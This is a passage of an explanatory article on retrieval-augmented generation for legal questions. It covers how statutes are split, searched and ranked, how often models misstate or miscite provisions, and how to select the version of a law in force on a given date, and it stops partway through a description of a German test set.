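# Retrieval-augmented generation for legal question answering: whether identical statutory materials make commercial assistants comparable

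## How statutes are supplied to a language model, and what "the same materials" can mean

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer. In legal use, the collection holds statutes, regulations and court decisions. Law firms buy RAG systems as part of commercial research services, and anyone with a chatbot can do something roughly similar by uploading a statute and asking about it. Several competing products can therefore work from the same statutes, which raises the question of whether their answers are equally reliable.

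A tenant in Los Angeles who moved out 45 days ago and has heard nothing from the landlord might ask how long the landlord can keep the deposit. The rule is in section 1950.5 of the California Civil Code. Under the California Legislature's *AB-2801 Tenancy* (2024), which amended that section, subdivision (h)(1) gives the landlord 21 calendar days after the tenant leaves to send an itemized statement and return the rest of the deposit. A landlord who cannot finish repairs in that time may deduct a good-faith estimate but has to send it with the statement, so this landlord is late either way.

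### From the question to the citation

Before the tenant types anything, the developer of a RAG system splits the statutes into *passages* and stores them in an index. This splitting is usually called chunking, as in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A passage may be a single *provision* (a numbered unit such as a section or paragraph), several provisions, or part of one.

When a question arrives, the *retriever*, the part of the system that searches, compares it with the stored passages and ranks them. It can match keywords, or it can convert the question and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and look for the closest fit. The collection of passages is often very large. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) includes a test set on American housing law with about 1.8 million statute passages and at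 most ten relevant statutes for each question.

Software then joins the top few passages, the tenant's question and some standing instructions into one text, the *prompt*. The *model* takes in the prompt and writes that the deadline is 21 days, so the landlord is late, citing section 1950.5(h)(1). Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) call this an open-book setting in *Hallucination-Free?*. In a *closed-book* test, the model has only what it learned in training. "Model" here means the language model alone, while an *assistant* is a commercial product built on one, with its own search, instructions, limits and interface.

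Any of these stages can go wrong. If the retriever returns paragraph (1) of subdivision (h) without paragraph (3), the model receives the deadline but not the rule on unfinished repairs, so it has enough evidence to answer some questions about the deposit but not others.

The finished answer is *correct* if it states the law and its result accurately, and *grounded* if the supplied passages support it, whether or not it is correct. An answer can be grounded but incorrect, most plainly when the supplied text is out of date. An older copy of the section, Santa Clara County Superior Court's *California Civil Code 1950.5*, lets a landlord demand up to two months' rent as a deposit on an unfurnished home. The limit is now one month for all but some small landlords. If a tenant asks how large a deposit a company with hundreds of unfurnished apartments may demand for a new lease, an answer of two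 months' rent would be grounded in the older copy but incorrect.

| | Passages support the answer (grounded) | Passages do not support the answer (ungrounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The prompt holds the newer text. The model answers "one month's rent". | The prompt holds the old text. The model answers "one month's rent" from memory. |
| Wrong | The prompt holds the old text. The model answers "two months' rent". | The prompt holds the newer text. The model answers "three months' rent". |

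Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" in a stricter, legal sense, which they acknowledge differs from its use in computer science. They call an answer "misgrounded" if it faithfully follows a source that doesn't apply. They count a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and by that definition they found that commercial legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Comparing percentages across papers therefore requires checking which sense of "grounded" each paper uses.

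The correct but ungrounded answer is hard to catch, because a score for correctness alone cannot reveal it. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) describes a model that got 92.7% of 300 three-option exam questions right with no text at all. With the right article in the prompt it got 94.3%, a gain of five questions. Its high score is therefore very weak evidence that it used the article. (The same paper cites another Polish test on which models started lower and gained a good deal from retrieval, so the problem lies partly in how much the model already knew.)

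### Four routes into the prompt

Statutory text can reach a model in four ways, and what mostly separates them is who picks the text.

Users can supply a statute by pasting it into the prompt. If a tenant pastes in section 1950.5, the model receives exactly that text. Researchers do the same when they want to exclude the effects of search. They supply the provisions on which the *reference answer*, the answer they score against, is based, and call this an *oracle condition*.

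A user who uploads a file chooses the document but usually not which passages the model receives. An assistant may put a short file into the prompt whole, but it will probably have to split a PDF of the entire Civil Code and search it, and the user may never learn which pieces reached the model.

The third route is a prepared index, where the vendor chooses the collection and the retriever selects the passages. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), describes the standard form as retrieving once and then generating. If the first search misses the deposit section, the system does not search again before answering.

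In the last route, which Mishra and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model runs its own searches. It decides when to search, what to search for and when it has enough material. *Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for Chinese law. One model, the "Lawyer", chooses at each turn whether to search the statutes, search past criminal cases or stop. A second component fetches and ranks material from a collection that includes some 49,000 articles of laws and judicial interpretations. A third writes the answer from the collected material. Given the deposit question, such a system could find the 21-day rule first and then search again for the exception on repairs.

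Legal-R1, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averaged 60.3 points on two Chinese legal benchmarks. Two systems of the same size that used embedding models for retrieval averaged about 38, so the retrieval method matters a good deal. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, a model about 35 times larger, averaged 66.5 without any search. It also acted as judge for half of the scores, which could have biased them in its favor, though it was ahead on the conventional scores too.

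### Why anyone supplies the text

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for adding a retriever. The law keeps changing while a trained model's knowledge stays fixed, and models tend to produce statements with no basis in any source.

A model's memory of the law is approximate even when the law has not changed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models did worst on the most complex questions but also scored lower on some of the simplest, those asking for an exact definition or a precise citation. A model can reproduce the general content of a rule and still get its number wrong. *GRACE* (2026), on Canadian law, gives an extreme case. With the relevant act in the prompt, 19.5% of one small model's citations had no support in the source text. Without the act, the model still cited provisions in fluent legal style, but the unsupported share rose to 83.2%. Its developers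 had trained it on questions with the act attached, so the increase may well be smaller for other models. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites research in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), the most recent study of whether supplied text helps, tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. The models answered from memory, then with the statute sections the court had used, and then with a tool for searching the statutes. Only five of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) recalled any Thai law from memory. With the search tool, 27 of the 33 models improved and six got worse. The best score was 7.78 out of 10 on the scale Thai bar examiners use. Access to the statutes therefore helps most models a lot, but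 their scores still differ widely.

### What three models cited with no text in front of them

Knowing how far models differ without shared text helps show what shared text might equalise. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) provide the best figures on this in *Place Matters*, and the late deposit is one of their test questions. They rewrote posts from a Reddit legal advice forum as 100 short scenarios, removed every hint of location, and then set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. A quarter of the scenarios concerned housing, a quarter employment, a quarter family matters, and the rest crime and traffic.

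In late 2024, the team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the models behind popular chatbots at the time. Each model had to answer the question, cite a law with an exact reference, and summarise the provision cited. The team asked ten times and kept the most frequent response, which gave 900 responses in all. Two lawyers looked up the references and compared each summary with the real text. They marked a summary as a minor hallucination if it was accurate in most essential respects (for instance, if the reference was one subsection off) and as a major one if it was less accurate.

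Over half of the responses, 54%, contained a hallucination, and 36% contained a major one. By topic the rates were:

| Topic | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Housing | 64.9% |
| Crime and traffic | 54.7% |
| Family | 51.1% |
| Employment | 44.0% |

The rate also varied by location, from 45% in Los Angeles to 55% in London and 61% in Sydney. Models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times and got it at least partly wrong every time. They cited the wrong provision or misstated a provision's contents, but invented a whole statute in only 0.5% of responses.

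Such an error can be small, as in the deposit question. The model correctly answered "21 days" but cited section 1950.5(g)(1). The lawyers found the rule at (h)(1) and recorded a minor hallucination. However, the older copy from Santa Clara County Superior Court has the rule at (g)(1). The 2024 act moved it to (h)(1) by inserting a new subdivision about photographs, so the model had probably learned the old numbering. People also make this mistake. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Residential tenancies* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, places the rule at (h)(1) on one page and at (g) on another.

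The three models had similar overall hallucination rates, at 52% for GPT-4o, 53% for Gemini and 56% for Claude. But all three named the same law for about 40% of the combinations of scenario and city, and the same pinpoint provision for only 8%.

Some of that disagreement is harmless, since more than one provision can bear on a problem. Some of it comes from Gemini, which replied in 75 of its 300 responses that no written law applied; Claude did so once. Those replies also lower Gemini's error rate, because Curran and colleagues kept them in the total without counting them as hallucinations. Without them, 71% of Gemini's remaining responses contained a hallucination, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude. The similar averages were therefore partly a result of how the responses were counted. The models are now two years old, so the percentages don't show how current products perform,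 but the result is still a reason not to compare assistants by a single average.

### Same law, same files, same passages

Sellers of legal research tools have tended to attribute the tools' reliability to the text they draw on. Thomson Reuters, in a statement that Magesh and colleagues quote, said it avoids hallucinations by "relying on the trusted content within Westlaw", its research service. If reliability depended only on content, two assistants with the same content would be equally reliable. But "the same content" can mean at least three things.

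Assistants have the same law in the loosest sense if they all cover the California Civil Code, but they may hold different editions. One could have the older court copy, another the 2024 text, and a third the text after the October 2025 amendment on how landlords return security deposits, which CalMatters' *AB 414* (2025) summarises. Assistants can also differ in how they split the text and in their retriever, model and instructions. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) found that three tools differed in how well they answered questions about state unemployment statutes.

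Giving both assistants the *same files* ensures that they receive the same edition and wording, but they may still process those files differently. One might give its model the whole of subdivision (h), and the other only the paragraph with the 21-day rule. The second model would then have to answer questions about unfinished repairs without the relevant text, either by guessing or by relying on what it learned in training.

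With the *same passages*, the statutory text in the two prompts is identical. The model, the instructions around the text, and whatever the model learned in training can still vary. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports that hallucination rates differed between answering models even when they used the same retriever.

How statutes are supplied largely determines how closely the materials in a comparison can match. Pasting gives each model the same passages, and uploading gives each the same files, but a vendor's index usually guarantees only the same law. Comparison is harder still when a model searches for itself, because it chooses its own passages, so swapping the model also changes the text. Legal-R1 offers one way around this. Pang and colleagues trained the component that searches separately from the one that writes the answer, so the same evidence can be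 given to several different answer-writing models.

Giving assistants identical passages should remove much of the disagreement that Curran and colleagues measured, since models given only section 1950.5 are unlikely to cite anything else. It is much less obvious that they would agree on whether the repair exception covers this landlord, or on what to tell a tenant whose case the passages do not settle.

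## How indexing and search decide which provisions the model sees

A developer has to decide which laws to collect, where to split them, what to attach to each piece, how to search the pieces and how many to pass to the model. Two assistants with the same law can differ in any of these choices.

### Collecting and splitting the code

American states publish their codes in no standard format, so Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, took the text from the legal publisher Justia. Their collection, StateCodes, holds 1.8 million sections of statute from all 50 states and 2.2 million sections of regulation from only 45, so it lacks any rule that appears only in the other five states' regulations. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, gathered 131 Korean laws on fire safety. In about 2% of the provisions, the official website shows tables and formulas as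 pictures, which a text search cannot read, so they had GPT-4o transcribe the pictures and then corrected the results by hand. A developer who skipped that step could still accurately say that a product covers Korean fire-safety law, even though its searches would miss those tables and formulas.

The crudest way to split a code is to cut it every fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words), usually with some overlap between neighbouring pieces. Another is to follow the statute's own divisions, such as sections and subsections. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) compared 21 indexing strategies on the German Civil Code (BGB), using 525 questions in lay language. It measured Recall@10, the share of the relevant sections that appear in the first ten results. Whole subsections scored 0.47 and whole sections 0.46, and even the best method missed more than half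 of the relevant sections. Fixed-length pieces and pieces with boundaries chosen by a language model did worst. The language-model boundaries also took over nine hours to compute, compared with 51 seconds for plain sections.

Prior and colleagues give an example of a badly placed boundary between passages. Section 112(1) of the BGB has two sentences. The first gives a minor full capacity to make the contracts a business involves if the minor's legal representative has authorised the business with the family court's approval. The second excludes any transaction for which the representative would need the court's approval. The language model that chose the boundaries put the first sentence at the end of one passage, after section 111, and the second at the start of the next, before section 113.

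Suppose a 17-year-old shopkeeper asks whether she can sign a contract of the excluded kind on her own. Because her question is about running a business, the retriever may well rank the passage with the permission high. The passage with the exception is mostly about revoking authorisations and taking jobs, so it could easily rank too low to be retrieved. If it does, the model receives only the statement that a minor has unlimited capacity for business transactions, and its answer of yes is wrong even though it is grounded in the retrieved text.

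The recall figures understate this damage because Prior and colleagues counted a whole section as retrieved whenever any piece of it came back. Some systems do give the model the whole section. Hariri and Ho searched pieces of 1,000 tokens, none of which crossed a section boundary, and then put the entire section containing each retrieved piece into the prompt. This would restore the shopkeeper's exception, but it can also make the prompt very long, since the longest statutory section in StateCodes runs to 332,000 words.

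*StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) keeps a section whole if it exceeds the length limit by no more than half, and splits longer sections between sentences. On 3,730 Thai questions written by other researchers, a relevant section appeared in the top five results for 86%, compared with 59% when the text was split into fixed-size pieces. Nearly 30% of the Thai sections were too long to fit in a fixed-size piece. On 501 questions about Indian criminal procedure, which Singh and colleagues supplied themselves, the share rose from 56% to 80%. They attribute 88% of that gain to the splitting and the rest to a better search method. They did not test whether the answers improved.

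### Attaching headings and context

A provision taken out of its code no longer shows where it came from. For example, two sections of the Thai Revenue Code impose charges for late payment in such similar wording that an embedding search can hardly distinguish them, although they are in different chapters and cover different obligations. Singh and colleagues therefore put the name of the law, the chapter and the section number at the top of every passage before indexing it.

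The same confusion arises between whole documents. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) reports that standard legal phrasing often leads retrievers to the wrong document, and that adding a short summary of the document to each passage greatly reduces the problem. Generic summaries worked better than ones that experts had designed around the key legal variables.

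A more expensive option is to have a language model read the document and write a sentence or two for each passage about where it fits. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) describes the tests Anthropic ran when it introduced the method. On code, fiction and scientific papers, the added context cut the rate of failed searches by 35%, and by 49% when the keyword index used it too. But when Prior and colleagues tried a version of this on the BGB, it scored clearly below plain sections. A well-drafted legal code may already contain most of the context that the extra sentences would supply, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

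### From two rankings to one prompt

Keyword search usually means BM25, a formula that scores a passage by how often the question's words occur in it. Rare words count for more, and long passages get no advantage from their length. BM25 is good at finding "section 92.103" but fails when the question and the statute use different words. Embedding search, which compares lists of numbers that represent meaning, handles paraphrase better but exact citations worse, so many legal search systems run both and merge the results.

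The difficulty in merging is that a BM25 score and an embedding similarity are on unrelated scales. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, got around it by throwing the scores away and keeping only the positions. For a passage *d*, reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) adds up one fraction for each ranking:

RRF(*d*) = Σ 1 / (*c* + rank of *d*)

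The constant *c* keeps a single first-place ranking from determining the final order. Cormack and colleagues set it at 60 after a pilot study and found that the exact value made little difference.

As an example of the arithmetic, suppose a Texas tenant who moved out five weeks ago asks whether the landlord should have returned the deposit by now. Justia's *Section 92.103. Obligation to Refund* (2024) requires a refund by the 30th day after the tenant leaves, but it opens with "Except as provided by Section 92.107". Under that exception, in FindLaw's *PROP § 92.107. Tenant's Forwarding Address* (2024), the landlord owes nothing yet if the tenant has not supplied a forwarding address in writing. Justia's *Section 92.104. Retention of Security Deposit; Accounting* (2023) covers deductions, and section 92.001 of the Texas Legislature's *Property Code* defines terms for the whole chapter. Suppose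 also that an index held only these four sections and the two searches ranked them as follows (the ranks are invented).

| Section | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | RRF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.103, refund by day 30 | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.03252 |
| 92.104, deductions | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227 |
| 92.107, forwarding address | 4 | 2 | 1/64 + 1/62 = 0.03175 |
| 92.001, definitions | 3 | 4 | 1/63 + 1/64 = 0.03150 |

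If the system passes on only the top two provisions, the model receives the deadline and the rule on deductions, and the resulting answer is that the landlord is late. That answer is wrong for a tenant who never sent an address. The embedding search alone ranked the exception second, but merging the results moved it out of the top two.

Whether merging rankings helps depends on how good the weaker one is. In general web and news searches, Cormack and colleagues found that RRF beat the best single system by 4% to 5% on average. On the Korean fire-safety questions, BM25 found 23% of the relevant provisions in its top ten, while two embedding models found 49% and 54%. Adding BM25's keyword ranking lowered each embedding model's result by about four percentage points.

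Many systems then apply a *reranker*, a slower model that reads the question together with each shortlisted passage and reorders the list. Evidence that rerankers help in law is mixed. Singh and colleagues cite a test on contracts in which a general-purpose reranker cut recall in the top 64 results from 61% to 48%. *LRAGE* (2025) tested several rerankers on Korean bar exam questions with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The best one raised the model's score in public law from 35% to 40%. In criminal law, the same reranker raised the score by five points to 17.5%, still below the 27.5% the model scored without retrieval.

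The last step is to keep only the top *k* passages. Hariri and Ho kept five and *LRAGE* kept three by default, but vendors seldom publish their number. A larger *k* is more likely to include an exception, but it also brings in more irrelevant text, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt.

### What makes statutes hard to search

Most search engines treat each passage as a standalone document, but legislators draft statutes expecting people to read the provisions together.

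Definitions are the clearest example. The Texas rule on deductions forbids landlords from charging for "normal wear and tear", but the definition is in section 92.001, two subchapters earlier.

A question about scuffed floors shares no words with a list of definitions, so neither kind of search is likely to return the list. Prior and colleagues point out that the BGB also often uses defined terms without citing their definitions. A provision that mentions a "consumer" relies on the definition in section 13 but doesn't cite that section, so software that follows citations would miss it.

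Explicit cross-references look easier, because a program can detect them. *CRAwLeR* tests how far that goes. In one of its examples, the question is who gets their costs back if a police officer fails to finish training through the officer's own fault. The passage with the answer provides for reimbursing the police "in the cases referred in paragraph 4(1)", and only paragraph 4(1) mentions fault. The passage that resembles the question therefore lacks the answer, and the passage with the answer barely resembles the question. Jalocha and Michelsen built Danish and Polish test sets of this kind, leaving out questions that an ordinary retriever could already solve. Their best systems, which added model-written context to each passage, got the right passage into the top ten 55% and 59% of the time. Even then, the passage that merely explained the reference often ranked above the one with the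 answer. (By their own check, about a fifth of the questions were flawed, so the true figures could be somewhat different.)

Developers can follow references at several points. Singh and colleagues copy the text of the cited provision into the passage before indexing, which gained 2.3% on Thai questions that involve cross-references. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a system for the Japanese Civil Code that runs a keyword search and then adds every article that the retrieved articles cite, which typically turns ten candidates into 11 to 17. In earlier work on Thai law, Akarajaradwong and colleagues placed each cited section directly below the section that cites it. If section A cites U and W, and B cites X, the order A, B, C becomes A, U, W, B, X, C. In the Texas example, this would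 put the forwarding-address exception right after the 30-day rule. But the added sections push lower-ranked ones down (C falls from third place to sixth), and Singh and colleagues note that the method did not consistently improve the final answers.

Delegation makes the chain of provisions longer. Korean fire-safety law runs from an act to an enforcement decree, an enforcement rule and then a technical standard, and the number needed to answer a question is often in the standard. Chae and colleagues took 876 real questions from a government petition portal, where fire officials had answered them with citations. In one, the petitioner asks whether an open corridor counts toward the floor area when deciding if a storey is "windowless", a status that brings demanding equipment requirements. A search readily finds the decree that defines a windowless storey. But that decree takes its method of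 measuring floor area from another decree, issued under the Building Act, that measures to the centrelines of the walls and contains nothing about fire.

Their remedy, structure-aware reranking, uses the citations as votes. An embedding search produces an initial ranking, and each top result passes part of its score to the provisions it cites. The formula shrinks the votes of provisions that cite many others, and shrinks the votes that go to provisions that everything cites, such as an opening article. If *s* is a provision's original similarity to the question and *B* is the sum of its votes, its new score is

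*s* + β × *B* × (1 − *s*)

where β sets how much citations count. The last factor means that a provision already near the top gains little, while a distant one with good connections can climb. Recall@10 rose from 48.7% to 53.3% with the weaker embedding model, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% with the stronger one. Citations clearly carry information that similarity misses. Most of what the retrievers failed to find, though, they still failed to find.

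Search can also miss relevant provisions when a question uses different words from the statute. Housing Statute QA, the test set on American housing law by Zheng and colleagues, consists of 6,853 yes-or-no questions adapted from a database of eviction law that legal researchers had compiled by hand. One question is whether Alabama law specifies "rebuttals" available to tenants facing eviction, but the relevant statutes use the terms defenses, counterclaims and waiver. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in vocabulary between questions and relevant statutes averages 0.09, compared with 0.27 in a standard test built from Google searches. BM25 ranked at least one relevant statute in the top ten for 41% of the questions, and an embedding model, E5-large, did so for 51%, although both searched only the statutes of the right state.

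Finding the right statute here takes some legal reasoning before the search begins. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write down the legal issues in each question and the rules that might govern them, then added that text to the query. This raised retrieval scores by ten points for BM25 and two for E5-large. It didn't help a much larger embedding model, probably because that model could already match the questions to the relevant rules. Giving GPT-4o mini the retrieved statutes raised its answer accuracy by 23.5 points, to about 72%.

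Lay questions can obscure the legal issue even more. In the German test set, someone asks by when a tenant can demand her deposit back after a change of landlord. The answer relies on two sections, one of which has a heading that mentions compensation claims and the right of removal but not deposits.

### How much the retriever matters to the answer

In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) designed an experiment to separate the retriever's effect on answers from the language model's. They split the Criminal Charge Book of the Judicial College of Victoria, Australia, into 4,876 passages of at most 512 tokens. For each of 100 randomly chosen passages, they wrote a difficult question that, as far as possible, only that passage could answer, and worded it as differently from the passage as they could. They then ran every combination of three embedding models and two language models, Gemini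 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with all other settings at their defaults. Both language models received the same passages from a given retriever, so the design compares them on the same source material.

GPT-5.2 also acted as the judge. It marked an answer correct if it entailed the reference answer, and grounded if the retrieved passages supported it, relevant or not. The results, in percent, were:

| Retriever | Right passage found | Correct: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct: GPT-5.2 | Grounded: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grounded: GPT-5.2 |
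|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52 | 77 | 76 | 96 | 87 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53 | 75 | 73 | 92 | 82 |

Changing the language model while keeping the same retriever moves the correctness score by one or two points, whereas changing the retriever moves it by up to 20. Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval is the main driver of performance in legal RAG.

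GPT-5.2 was two points ahead of Gemini on groundedness with Kanon 2, but nine and ten points behind with the two weaker retrievers. When the search went badly, the two models were about equally likely to be right, but GPT-5.2's answers, right or wrong, more often included things that the passages did not contain. A user who checks citations would notice that difference, but a table of correct answers would not show it.

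Butler and Butler classify failures by checking first whether the answer is grounded. An ungrounded answer is a *hallucination*, even if it happens to be correct. A grounded but incorrect answer is a *retrieval error* if the right passage was missing and a *reasoning error* if that passage was retrieved. When the retriever misses the passage and the model then invents a rule, the failure therefore counts as a hallucination, not a retrieval error. Hallucinations averaged 5.7% for Gemini and 11.3% for GPT-5.2, and some of each model's hallucinations began with a failed search.

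To check that the differences were more than luck, they fitted a regression to the 600 answers:

*y* = α (question) + β (retriever) + γ (language model) + δ (retriever and model together) + error

Here *y* is 1 if an answer is, say, correct and 0 if it is not. The α term accounts for each question's difficulty, so that β and γ compare systems on equally difficult questions, and δ measures how much better or worse a pairing does than its two parts would predict. For correctness, the retriever had a clear effect (p < 0.001), but neither the language model's effect (p = 0.50) nor the interaction (p = 0.96) was distinguishable from zero. For groundedness, all three were statistically significant. The gap in groundedness between language models therefore depends on the retriever, so a single ranking of them would mislead.

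The finding about retrievers should be discounted somewhat. Nearly all of the effect comes from Kanon 2, a product of Isaacus, which Butler and Butler disclose that they founded. Replacing OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large with Google's Gemini Embedding 001 changes correctness by only two or three points, hardly more than switching language models does. Questions written to avoid the passage's vocabulary may also favor an embedding model trained on legal text. With 100 questions, a gap of one or two points is one or two answers, so the experiment shows only that any difference in correctness between the language models was too small for it to detect, not that they are equally correct.

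The corpus matters too. The Charge Book is a guide for judges who direct juries in criminal trials, and it explains in prose the statute and case law on each offence in one place. Each question aims at a single passage, so the test hardly involves definitions in distant sections, chains of delegation or exceptions that sit apart from their rules. With the two weaker retrievers, at least 20 of the 100 answers in every combination were correct even though the labelled passage was missing. Other passages may have covered the point, or the models may have learned it in training.

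### A harder test on state unemployment law

Hariri and Ho ran a similar test of retriever and model combinations on actual statutes and regulations, and found that the choice of retriever mattered much less. Their dataset, LaborBench, comes from an annual report comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws, which lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months preparing. The full set has about 3,700 questions, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* later used it to compare research tools. Hariri and Ho's experiments used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state defines "employer" differently from the federal statute, and searched only the unemployment laws within StateCodes.

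The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a system's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true "yes" cases that it identifies), so a system cannot do well by answering "yes" to everything. Retrieval raised the average F1 from 0.481 to 0.665. The best combination, Google's Gemini retriever with the model DeepSeek V3, reached 0.691.

Changing either the retriever or the model made little difference to F1 scores. With DeepSeek V3 held fixed, the four retrievers gave scores between 0.663 and 0.691. With OpenAI's retriever held fixed, the five models ranged from 0.635 to 0.688. These were small or inexpensive models from 2024, and current ones would very likely score higher. But models with similar scores made different kinds of errors, and newer models could too. With the Gemini retriever, GPT-4o mini caught 90% of the true "yes" cases, but only 55%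 of its "yes" answers were right. Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the same retriever, scored about 67% on both measures. Their F1 scores were less than two points apart. Someone checking whether a state departs from federal law would get many false alarms from GPT-4o mini and many missed differences from Gemini 1.5 Flash.

A better retriever could not have fixed most of the errors. Hariri and Ho checked 30 outputs by hand and found the right section among the five retrieved in 93% of them. Even when the right section was retrieved, only 77% of the answers were correct. Thirty is a small sample, but the errors they describe look like misreadings of text. For example, the federal and Colorado statutes use almost identical wording to define an employer as someone who had a worker on 20 days, each in a different calendar week. Gemini gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks.

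## Finding the version of a statute that applied on the relevant date

A search can return the right section in the wrong version, because legislatures rewrite sections without renumbering them. Article 219 of the French tax code, for example, sets the standard rate of corporate tax, which fell from 33⅓% for 2018 to 31%, 28%, 26.5% and then 25% in 2022. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) gathered the dated versions of the whole code and counted an average of almost six per article. The article on tax-exempt income has had 94 versions.

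An *amendment* changes the wording of a provision. The new wording takes effect on the *commencement date*, which can be long after the vote. French finance laws, for example, have deferred some articles to as late as 2031. A *repeal* removes a provision from the current code, but courts usually still apply it to events that happened while it was in force. A *transitional rule* determines whether the old or new text applies to an event.

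China needed rules for choosing between old and new law in 2021, when its Civil Code replaced several older statutes. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the starting point is non-retroactivity, meaning that the law in force when the events happened governs them. Exceptions apply, for instance, where the earlier law had a gap or the new rule better protects the parties' rights. A court hearing a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 therefore starts with the law in force in 2016 and then checks whether an exception applies.

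### The same email, a month apart

Section 574b of the BGB, the German Civil Code, governs how a tenant objects, on grounds of hardship, to a landlord's notice of termination. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing, which in German law means a letter signed by hand. Since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. An objection emailed on 20 December 2024 was therefore invalid, but would have been valid if sent on 20 January 2025.

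Suppose both tenants ask about it in 2026, and the model's training data end in mid-2024. The date of the email determines which version of the statute governs, while the date of the question determines only which version is current. The end of the training data limits which versions the model could have learned.

| Email sent | Correct answer | Model answering from memory | Model given only the current text |
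|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | Invalid | Invalid (right) | Valid (wrong) |
| 20 January 2025 | Valid | Invalid (wrong) | Valid (right) |

In the January case, the model wrongly applies a superseded rule because it never learned the new one. In the December case, it wrongly applies the newest rule to an event that the older rule governs. Supplying the current statute corrects the first error but can cause the second. A test limited to recent events would miss the second error.

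Models are poor at recalling the law as it stood on a given date. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou et al., 2026) tested whether models could recite Chinese provisions as they stood in particular years. All of the models did best on versions from around the end of their training data and worse on earlier and later ones. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng et al., 2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date and asked which version was in force, and the best model got about 61% right.

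Even a model that has learned both versions of a statute tends to cite the newer one. Huang and colleagues used 51,956 Chinese judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the Civil Code and half under earlier statutes. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied. A model's score was the number of provisions that both it and the court cited, in the same version, divided by the number that either cited. Every model scored above 70% on the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors were citations to the Civil Code where an older statute governed.

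When shown a provision on its own, the same models could identify the statute it came from at least 88% of the time, so ignorance of the statutes doesn't explain their errors on old-law cases. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law was retroactive raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on those cases from about 14% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to between 10% and 13%. A vendor's standing instructions, which users seldom see, could therefore change how often an assistant applies the right version of a statute, and the effect could vary by model.

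### Searching the law as of a date

The usual remedy is an *as-of filter*. The developer stores every version of every provision with the dates on which it took effect and lapsed. When a question arrives, software finds the relevant date in it and discards every version that was not in force that day:

keep a version if start date ≤ relevant date < end date

Ordinary ranking can't identify which version of a statute applied on a given date. Successive versions of an article are nearly identical, often differing in a single rate or deadline, so an embedding search can barely distinguish them. Developers also can't rely on the model to specify the right version in its query. Fan and colleagues found that search agents rarely include a date when they write their own queries.

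Some systems remove the versions of a statute that did not apply on the relevant date and then search the rest, while Cymbler and colleagues find the article and then pick its version.

Either way, the relevant date has to be identified, and this is the weak point. In the BGB example, the decisive event is the tenant's objection. If the landlord's notice arrived on 20 December and the tenant emailed the objection on 10 January, the question contains two dates with an amendment between them. A filter set to the first date would give the model the old text, and the model would follow that text and wrongly report that the email was invalid. Huang and colleagues note more generally that filtering by date cannot by itself identify the legally decisive event or apply the exceptions to non-retroactivity.

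### The German test of both errors

The section 574b case comes from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), the fullest test of as-of filtering on questions that need legal reasoning. The test has 312 question-and-answer pairs built from six German statutes, covering civil, tax, commercial, building and criminal procedure law. Germany publishes no official machine-readable record of past versions, so the researchers used a private website, buzer.de. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 697 candidate pairs. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer rejected more than half, some because the amendment was only editorial and others because the result was the same under either version.

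The questions fall into three groups:

- *Post-cutoff* (115 questions): the events follow an amendment made after 1 November 2024, later than the tested models' training data. This exposes outdated memory.
- *Pre-amendment* (113): an older version governs, and the current one gives the wrong answer. In one case a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017 without asking an available judge. That was unlawful then, but an exception for drunk driving took effect that August.
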